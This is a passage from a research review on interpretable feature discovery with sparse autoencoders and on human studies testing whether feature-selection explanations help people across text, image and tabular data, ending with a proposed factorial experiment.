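Precision is the share of texts matching the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that match the name. Suppose a feature's separation score is 0.20, precision is 95%, recall is 90%, and 90% of texts lack the feature and the concept. The name's score can be at most 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 lower than the feature's, so it must be at least 0.09.

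This guarantee is often too weak to be useful. If precision and recall were both 84%, the limit would be about 0.18, but most of the patterns that Movva and colleagues found in headlines scored between 0.09 and 0.16. The names could therefore have lost all their predictive power, so the researchers had to test them on new texts.

### Patterns in headlines and speeches

Movva and colleagues used HypotheSAEs to find 20 patterns in each of three datasets: headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews, and speeches from the US Congress. A language model labeled new texts using only the patterns' names, and a regression tested whether each pattern still predicted the outcome after accounting for the other 19. Forty-five of the 60 patterns did, compared with 20 to 24 for each of three other methods. Processing more than 100,000 speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

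Headlines that mentioned surprise got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. Upworthy showed visitors one of two headlines for the same article at random, so the difference in clicks came from the headlines. But two headlines can differ in many ways, so the data don't prove that surprise itself attracted readers.

For the speeches, the researchers compared their patterns with an earlier study's list of 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. One of these, "oil companies", was more common among Democrats. Like "problems" in the car-product reviews, the phrase predicts the label, but readers can't tell why without knowing the context, in this case what Democrats said about oil companies. HypotheSAEs found the pattern "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

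The final version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* tests what the autoencoder contributes. The best alternative found 30 significant patterns, compared with 45 for the autoencoder, and the alternative's names were more generic. In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones.

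The lasso looks for patterns across the whole dataset, so it can miss a pattern that points in opposite directions in different groups and cancels out overall. A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), therefore lets researchers account for other variables, such as policy area or time period, when they select features.

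### Other ways to find features in text

Developers train language models partly on preference data, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to find out what these people prefer. Its autoencoder learns from the difference between the two responses' embeddings and has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A regression then estimates how each feature affects the choice, controlling for the difference in length.

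Preferences about refusals differed greatly between datasets. On LMArena, a website where users compare language models, responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often. In HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing won 14 points less often. A developer who combined the two datasets could therefore train a model on contradictory preferences. When the researchers relabeled the harmful examples from LMArena, safety improved by 37% on a standard test and general performance did not fall.

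Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a more general toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. It uses an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The toolkit runs each document through the model and records every feature's strongest activation. It compares two datasets by finding the features whose frequencies differ most, which requires no outcome variable or regression. The researchers used it to compare ten language models on the same prompts and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the others.

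*Dataset Featurization* (2025), by Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, instead chooses yes-or-no descriptions from which a language model can best reconstruct the original texts. The global selector of Abid and colleagues does something similar with table columns.

### Learning, ratings and automatic checks

These methods clearly find real patterns, but the evidence that they help people understand a dataset is much thinner.

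| Method | People learned something measurable | People rated the features | Programs checked the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Not tested | Three researchers found 24 of 30 helpful and 29 of 30 interpretable | 45 of 60 patterns held on new texts |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Not tested | Three researchers found 41 of 47 helpful and all 47 interpretable | 60.4% of annotators' explanations matched an active feature |
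| Toolkit of Jiang and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Recovered known differences and planted correlations |
| *Dataset Featurization* | Not tested | Not tested | Measured how well the features reconstructed texts and predicted preferences |

The ratings in the first two rows are high, but each set came from only three people, all of them researchers. They show that experts can make sense of the features and think they would be useful. But in the recipe experiment, ratings did not reflect a large difference in what people could do, so high ratings are not a reliable sign of learning.

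The explanations in the second row are more informative. Some annotators wrote down why they preferred a response, and the autoencoder never saw these explanations. A language model judged whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any of the features active for that pair of responses. The match rate was much higher than the 33.3% for random inactive features. This suggests that the features capture some of the reasons people gave, but it doesn't show that a developer who reads the list will understand the dataset better.

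Jiang and colleagues tested their toolkit by hiding ten unusual texts, some of them in Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The toolkit found the planted correlations, while a language model that read the texts directly often missed them when the order changed. The toolkit could help analysts, but measuring how much would require a study with people.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show one group the patterns that HypotheSAEs found in headlines and have another group spend the same time reading headlines with their click results. Both groups would then predict which headline in each new pair got more clicks. Plain examples might be hard to improve on, as they were with the imaginary animals in Sixt and colleagues' study.

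### Names that people can apply

A name can sound clear and still mean different things to different readers. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, require that two annotators who read only a feature's definition mostly agree on which texts have it. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

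Suppose two annotators each find a feature in 20% of texts and agree about 90% of the texts. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69, just below the 0.70 that Wang and colleagues require.

Their second requirement is that a feature should not merely restate the label. One method that Movva and colleagues compared with HypotheSAEs found that bad restaurant reviews express "disappointment with the overall dining experience". This predicts the rating well, but the reader learns nothing from it.

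Wang and colleagues use language models instead of an autoencoder to find features. One model receives pairs of similar texts with different labels and proposes features that could explain the difference. Two models then apply each feature's definition separately, and the program discards the feature if their agreement, measured by kappa, is too low. A feature that passes must also improve on predictions made with the earlier features alone, which tends to exclude features that restate the label.

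The annotators in this screening step are programs, but Wang and colleagues also recruited 232 people to check the results. People agreed more with one another, and with the language models, about these features than about those from an earlier method. They also judged the new features less likely to reveal the label. Agreement is better evidence than a rating of clarity because it shows that people could use the definitions consistently. But it doesn't show that they understood the dataset, since someone can apply a definition without knowing how the feature relates to the outcome.

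Agreement between language models can also overstate how clear a definition is to people. For one set of features of science and technology news, kappa was about 0.36 higher between the models than between people. The models may interpret definitions in similar ways, since their training data overlap.

A related problem is that different features from sparse autoencoders often share a name. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined the names that experts had given to 722 features from two language models. The experts used only 235 different names, and they called 101 features "plural nouns". Their notes showed that some of these features responded to plural nouns in algebra and others to plural nouns in scientific texts, which a reader could not tell from the name.

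Examples can help, but only if they include enough context. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) reports a pilot study in which five doctoral students used a tool to explore the features of a news classifier. The tool showed short extracts that activated each feature, but the students often wanted to see the whole article. When they copied an extract into the tool's test box, it didn't always activate the feature in the same way, because the missing text had also affected the original result. The study collected feedback about the tool and did not measure what the students had learned.

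The list of features can also change even if the dataset stays the same. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that autoencoders with different random starting points often learn different features. An analyst who runs the same method twice might therefore get two different descriptions of the same documents.

### Do automatic groups match the ones experts use?

Experts often think in larger units than words or pixels. A surgeon, for example, looks for the gallbladder and the liver. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) tested whether programs can find such units. They worked with experts to define what counts as a meaningful group of features in six datasets, then scored several common grouping methods.

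For the two medical datasets, the program scores each automatic group by its best overlap with any known body part. Overlap is the number of pixels the two share divided by the number in at least one of them. Each pixel gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if none do, and the final score is the average over all pixels.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, four showing the gallbladder and six showing the liver. A method puts the gallbladder and one liver pixel in one group, and the other five liver pixels in another. The overlaps are 4/5 and 5/6, which average to a final score of about 0.82. A single group containing the whole image would overlap with the liver by 6/10 and score 0.60, even though it doesn't separate the two organs.

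The other four datasets have no marked groups, so the experts' criteria are written as a formula. For example, a group of words from a conversation scores well if the words are close in meaning to a known category of polite language, such as apologies. The scores can't be compared between datasets.

| Dataset | Best grouping method | Everything in one group | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery images | 0.364 | 0.465 | 0.108 |
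| Chest X-rays | 0.342 | 0.215 | 0.043 |
| Maps of matter in the universe | 0.559 | 0.548 | 0.551 |
| Light from supernovas and other objects | 0.262 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Politeness in four languages | 0.685 | 0.607 | 0.648 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 0.118 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

On the surgery images, no method did as well as treating the whole image as one group. On the maps of matter, the best method barely beat random groups. The methods did better on X-rays, but a score of 0.342 is still far from a perfect 1. Another program, not radiologists, marked the body parts in the X-rays, so that score partly measures agreement between programs.

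On both text datasets, treating each word as its own group scored higher than using larger groups such as phrases and sentences. Hong and Roth's language-model judge had rated a sentence as more useful than a word. The two results are compatible, because a word can fit an expert's category well and still give too little context to predict an answer.

These scores measure how well groups match what experts already know, which is useful when a surgeon needs to understand a program's explanations. They are less useful for judging discoveries. Jin and colleagues give the example of the word "puppy", which might appear mostly in joyful comments even though it doesn't itself express an emotion. A method that selected it would score lower on agreement with psychologists, even though the pattern it found in the dataset is real.

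## Does a result found on one kind of data hold on another?

A result on one kind of data is weak evidence about another, and it may not hold even from one table to another. Few researchers have given people the same test on more than one kind of data. Hase and Bansal did so with film reviews and an income table, and LIME clearly helped people only on the table. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared two tables and found that the same explanations worked differently on each. They attributed this to how much people already knew about each subject. In both studies, however, the datasets differed in more than one way, so the cause of the different results is uncertain.

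### Film reviews and an income table

Hase and Bansal trained one classifier to sort single sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and another to predict from a table whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The classifiers were right 81% and 83% of the time. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part twice, with a different dataset and explanation the second time, and the final data came from 39 tests. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

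- LIME listed five features with their weights.
- Anchors gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output rarely changes.
- "Prototype" showed the most similar of the typical cases stored in a specially built classifier, with up to six features that mattered most to the match.
- "Decision boundary" showed a series of small edits that reversed the output.
- "Composite" combined the other four.

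Participants predicted the classifier's outputs before and after seeing explanations. They had to rely on memory in the forward test but could see the explanations in the counterfactual test. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The last two columns cover the same answers as the first two, grouped by test instead of by kind of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
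|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on the income table (p = .014) and Prototype in counterfactual simulation (p = .032). No explanation clearly helped people with film reviews.

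It is tempting to conclude that LIME works better on tables than on text, but the study doesn't establish that. The relevant number is the difference between the two gains:

(gain on the table) − (gain on the text) = 11.3 − 1.0 = 10.3 points

If we treat the two groups as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −3 to +23, so LIME could be far more useful on tabular data or no more useful. Its success on tabular data could also be partly luck. Even if none of the five explanations had any effect on either dataset, the lowest of ten independent p-values would be .014 or less about 13% of the time.

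Hase and Bansal's examples suggest one reason why LIME may have struggled with text. In one, changing "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" flipped the output from positive to negative. LIME's five selected words included all three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so nobody could have foreseen the flip from those weights. In this case LIME's estimates of the words' effects were wrong, and people might have done better with a more accurate list.

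Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the classifier "thought what it did". Composite got the second-highest average rating on the income table, 5.1, although it raised accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Across all the explanations, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on the table. These intervals are consistent with a weak link between ratings and accuracy, but ratings from one kind of data would poorly predict which explanations will work on another.

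### Two tables, different results

Wang and Yin ran two experiments with the same kind of data but different topics. In one, 782 people predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover.

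Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation or none. One, feature importance, showed how much each column mattered to the model overall. Another, feature contribution, showed how much each column raised or lowered a particular prediction. The other two were similar past cases and counterfactuals. For each of 32 cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's, and gave a final answer. Afterwards they answered factual questions about the model and rated their own understanding.

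The explanations had very different effects for the two topics. Wang and Yin confirmed this pattern in a larger paper, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), which added a third experiment and compared simpler and more complex models. They judged each explanation by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognize when the model was uncertain, and led them to trust it to the right degree. On the topic people knew little about, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the more familiar topic, feature contribution met more of these criteria than the other explanations, even when the model was complex.

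They propose that people use what they already know to make sense of an explanation. Someone who expects earlier offenses to raise the risk of reoffending only has to notice where the model departs from that expectation, but someone who has never thought about how elevation affects trees has to learn the effect of every column. If this is right, an experiment about income is not enough to conclude that LIME works on tables in general. A bank clerk may benefit from an explanation of a loan model, while a factory visitor may get nothing from the same kind of explanation of sensor readings.

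The account is plausible, but Wang and Yin didn't assign prior knowledge at random. The two subjects also differed in their columns, models and participants, any of which could have caused the different results. Participants also judged their own knowledge. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that most studies measure knowledge this way, and recommends that researchers test it objectively and repeat earlier studies with different groups of users.

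Results from Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge alone can't explain why findings differ between datasets. They chose topics that participants would know little about and replaced the class names with labels such as "Label 1". Training with importance scores still helped people on the wine data, but not on the forest data, which should have been about as unfamiliar. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the data either, because the type of model and the explanation method (LIME or SHAP) changed along with the dataset.

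In their experiment with wines and mushrooms, the same team kept the number of columns, the type of network and the accuracy of the explanations the same for both tables. Weights still worked better than a decision tree for wines when people relied on memory, while the tree worked better for mushrooms when people could see it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest this may be because the mushroom tree had two fewer endpoints and the mushroom data had more strongly nonlinear relationships, which a tree can capture but a set of weights can't.

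The size of the numbers may also matter. The team used a computer model to simulate a participant roughly adding up the weighted values in their head. The simulated answers were right 62.7% of the time on mushrooms but only 48.1% on wines, where the numbers were larger and harder to add. This is only a hypothesis about people, but it shows how two tables can differ in ways unrelated to their subject.

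Prior knowledge could also be harmful when a model behaves unexpectedly. In the car-product reviews that Qu and colleagues studied, "fit" counted as evidence of a negative review, and knowing the word's usual meaning did not help people. Chen, Liao and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that much depends on how people reconcile their intuition with what the AI tells them. An explanation may therefore seem to work well on familiar subjects partly because researchers have tested it on models that behave as people expect. None of the experiments described here varied whether the model agreed with common knowledge.

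### What changes between words, image regions and columns

Text, images and tables differ in several ways that could affect whether a feature selection helps. Researchers have studied some of these differences within one kind of data, but using their results to compare different kinds is still conjecture.

Features differ in how much they mean on their own. "Boring" suggests a bad review, whereas a patch of brown fur could belong to many animals. A table column has a name, but the name may be obscure. Zytek and colleagues worked with experts in several fields, including staff who screen reports about child welfare, and found that most confusion and distrust came from the features themselves rather than the model or the type of explanation. There is good evidence that this matters within text. In Treviso and Martins' experiment, a few words were enough for film reviews but not for pairs of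 sentences, where the answer depended on how the words fitted together. So two text tasks can differ more from each other than film reviews do from a table with clear column names.

The number of features also varies between kinds of data. The film reviews in the L2X experiment averaged 231 words, so a list of ten left out about 96% of the text. The "bittersweet" sentence has 11 words, and LIME selected five of them. The apartment table had eight columns. In experiments within one kind of data, shortening a list from eight columns to two helped people predict prices, while reducing six columns to three, or 32 image concepts to eight, made little or no difference to people's predictions. None of these experiments compared long and short inputs of different kinds, so we don't know whether people need a selection more when there is more to leave out. Hase and Bansal's results on single sentences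 may not apply even to full-length reviews.

Selected features are more likely to recur in some kinds of data than in others. Every applicant in a loan table has an income, so whatever a clerk learns about the income column will be useful for the next applicant, but a person who learns from one review that "bittersweet" counts as positive may never see the word again. This might explain why LIME helped only on the income table, though that is speculation. If so, LIME should do worse on text mainly in forward simulation, where people have to apply what they learned to new inputs. Hase and Bansal's published results combine either the two tests or the two datasets, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

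Selected words and columns usually show a feature's value, while selected image regions show only its location. This could explain why heatmaps helped people with huskies and wolves but not with foxes. But those experiments used different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of being able to see which property mattered.

### One study with text, an image and tables

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) covered language, vision and tabular data, but it measured how well people felt they understood. Its 128 participants saw seven explanations: a heatmap of the words in a biography, a heatmap of a circuit board, and five charts for tabular data, including ones made with LIME and SHAP. They saw each explanation twice, once alone and once with a description written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. They then rated the statement "I understand how the model works"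 from 1 to 5.

The description raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96. It helped least with the biography (+0.19) and most with the circuit board (+0.53), with the five tables in between. The differences between text, image and tables were not statistically significant (p = .10), and Truss and colleagues note that they couldn't have interpreted even a significant difference, because there was only one text and one image. The biography also had the highest ratings, which left less room for improvement.

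Another weakness of the circuit-board result is that the description could have made people more confident without teaching them how the model works. Participants read in it that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. They didn't have to predict an output or answer a question about the model, and none of them saw the model without an explanation. The experiment therefore shows that a written description makes a range of explanations feel clearer, but it doesn't show whether the explanations themselves help more on one kind of data than another.

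Truss and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which explanations improved people's performance overall. However, people may perform better without understanding more.

### Why comparing papers doesn't settle the question

Few studies directly compare different kinds of data, so this table sets the main human experiments on text beside those on images and tabular data.

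| Study | Data | What people saw | What they did | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Film reviews | Ten words from L2X | Guessed the label from the words | Mechanical Turk workers | 84% matched, no comparison group |
| Vo and colleagues | Film reviews | Ten words from AIM | Guessed the label from the words | 30 students | Better than L2X and LIME |
| Bang and colleagues | Film reviews | Five words from VIBI | Guessed the label from the words | Mechanical Turk workers | Unclear |
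| Bang and colleagues | Digits | Four patches from VIBI | Rated the patches | 16 graduate students | Similar to gradient scores |
| Hase and Bansal | Film reviews, income table | Five features from LIME | Predicted outputs before and after | 32 students | Clear gain on the table only |
| Wong and colleagues | Photographs | Five deep features | Picked the highest-scoring photograph | Mechanical Turk workers | Clear gain from a sparse layer |
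| Colin, Fel and colleagues | Photographs | Heatmaps | Predicted outputs for new photographs | 1,150 people | Gain on two tasks of three |
| Sixt and colleagues | Imaginary animals | Highlighted concepts | Said which attributes mattered | 240 people with degrees | Worse than plain examples |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Apartment table | Weights for two columns or eight | Predicted the model's price | 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers | Clear gain from two columns |
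| Ribeiro and colleagues | Tables, questions about photographs | Rules from Anchors | Predicted outputs, could skip cases | Students | Higher precision |
| Rossberg and colleagues | Telecom and medical tables | Five clearer columns | Chose the clearer of two texts | 60 people | Preferred clearer columns |
| Wang and Yin | Reoffending and forest tables | Importance or contribution of columns | Answered questions about the model | 782 and 561 people | Depended on the subject |
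| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Income, forest and wine tables | Importance scores or attributions | Predicted outputs from memory | 335 people | Clear gain in one comparison of six |
| Kim, Rudin and Shah | Recipes | Most probable ingredients | Sorted recipes into groups | 24 people | Worse than a typical recipe |

Studies that used different kinds of data also differed in nearly everything else. Most people in the text studies guessed a label from a few words, while most people in the table studies predicted a model's output from a full row of values. No team tried L2X on tabular data or asked people to guess a label from two columns alone. Of the experiments here, only Hase and Bansal's used the same explanations, tests and type of participant for both text and tables, and it was too small to measure the difference between them.

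The scores are not comparable either. People matched the classifier 84% of the time with the words L2X selected from film reviews, and 63% of the time with Wong and colleagues' deep features. Random guessing would have given 50% and 33%, so the film-review readers got about 69% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and the others about 45%. But anyone who reads English can recognize a positive review, whereas the people looking at deep features didn't know which class the features were for. The gap may be due more to the difference in questions than to the difference between words and images.

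A different measure can reverse a conclusion even when the data stay the same. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results from tests in which people guessed an AI system's answers did not predict results when people used the system to make actual decisions. People's opinions of the explanations did not predict their performance either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a comparison of three heatmap methods on ImageNet in which the best method depended on whether it was judged by people's own reports, objective tests or automatic measures.

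Experiments on different kinds of data usually differ in subject too. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists earlier experiments in which people made decisions with advice from AI. The ones that highlighted words were about fake reviews and toxic comments, and many of those that scored columns were about income, lending and crime. If highlights helped less than column scores, the reason could be the subject and how much people knew about it.

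A meta-analysis could correct for some of these differences if the studies overlapped enough. For example, it could separate the effect of the data from that of the measure if some teams had tested both text and tables with label guessing and others had tested both with prediction. But because one measure is used mainly for text and the other mainly for tables, no statistical adjustment can separate them. This may partly explain why findings on explanations seem so inconsistent, including those on selective explanations, which Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* as widely accepted to be human-friendly.

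### An experiment that could isolate the kind of data

A factorial experiment would solve this problem. Researchers would vary two or more things and test every combination, so they could measure each one's effect separately and see whether one changes the effect of another.

The imaginary animals from Sixt and colleagues' study would be a good starting point. Each animal has a few known attributes, such as leg position, color and block shape, and researchers could present the same animal as a picture, a row in a table or a short written description. The classifier would be a simple formula based on the attributes, so it would give the same output for an animal in every format, and the researchers would know exactly which attributes mattered. The explanations would therefore be equally accurate in all three formats, which would rule out the problem LIME had with "bittersweet".

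The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one format and one of four conditions: no explanation, the two most important attributes, two random attributes, or all the attributes with their scores.

Everyone would study the same animals with the classifier's outputs, then predict its outputs for new animals without an explanation, and finally predict the effect of changing one attribute. The researchers would compare how much the selection helped in each format:

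difference = (selection − none, in tables) − (selection − none, in text)

Prior knowledge would be a third factor. Nobody already knows anything about these animals, so the researchers could teach a random half of the participants some facts about them before the experiment, such as which type is more often red. Unlike Wang and Yin's comparison, this would change what people know without changing the columns or the model. Another group could see pictures with both a highlighted region and the name of the property that mattered, such as "color". If this group did much better than people who saw only the region, that would support the idea that heatmaps fail because they show only a location.

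Such an experiment needs many participants because the difference between two gains depends on four averages, each with its own error. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Researchers would need about 35 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain in one format. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the gains in two formats, they would need about 71 people in each of four groups, or four times as many in total. The full design has 12 combinations of format and explanation, so it would need about 850 people, or 1,700 with both levels of prior knowledge. This is feasible, since several of the experiments in the table had more than 1,000 participants. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many people.

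Researchers could save money by first running the experiment with SimEvals, the programs that Chen and colleagues trained in place of participants, and dropping any explanation that contains no useful information in a given format. They would still need to test the rest on people, because small differences between the programs' scores did not match differences in people's performance.

One set of animals wouldn't be enough, for the same reason one biography and one circuit board weren't enough for Truss and colleagues. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other subjects that fit all three formats, such as apartments shown as floor plans, table rows and written listings. Even then, a listing written from a table is tidier than a real film review, and a floor plan is simpler than a photograph. The experiment would show whether format matters when the information is the same,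 but real text and images also differ in the information they contain. Researchers would therefore need to follow it with tests on ordinary reviews, photographs and tables, using the same measure throughout.
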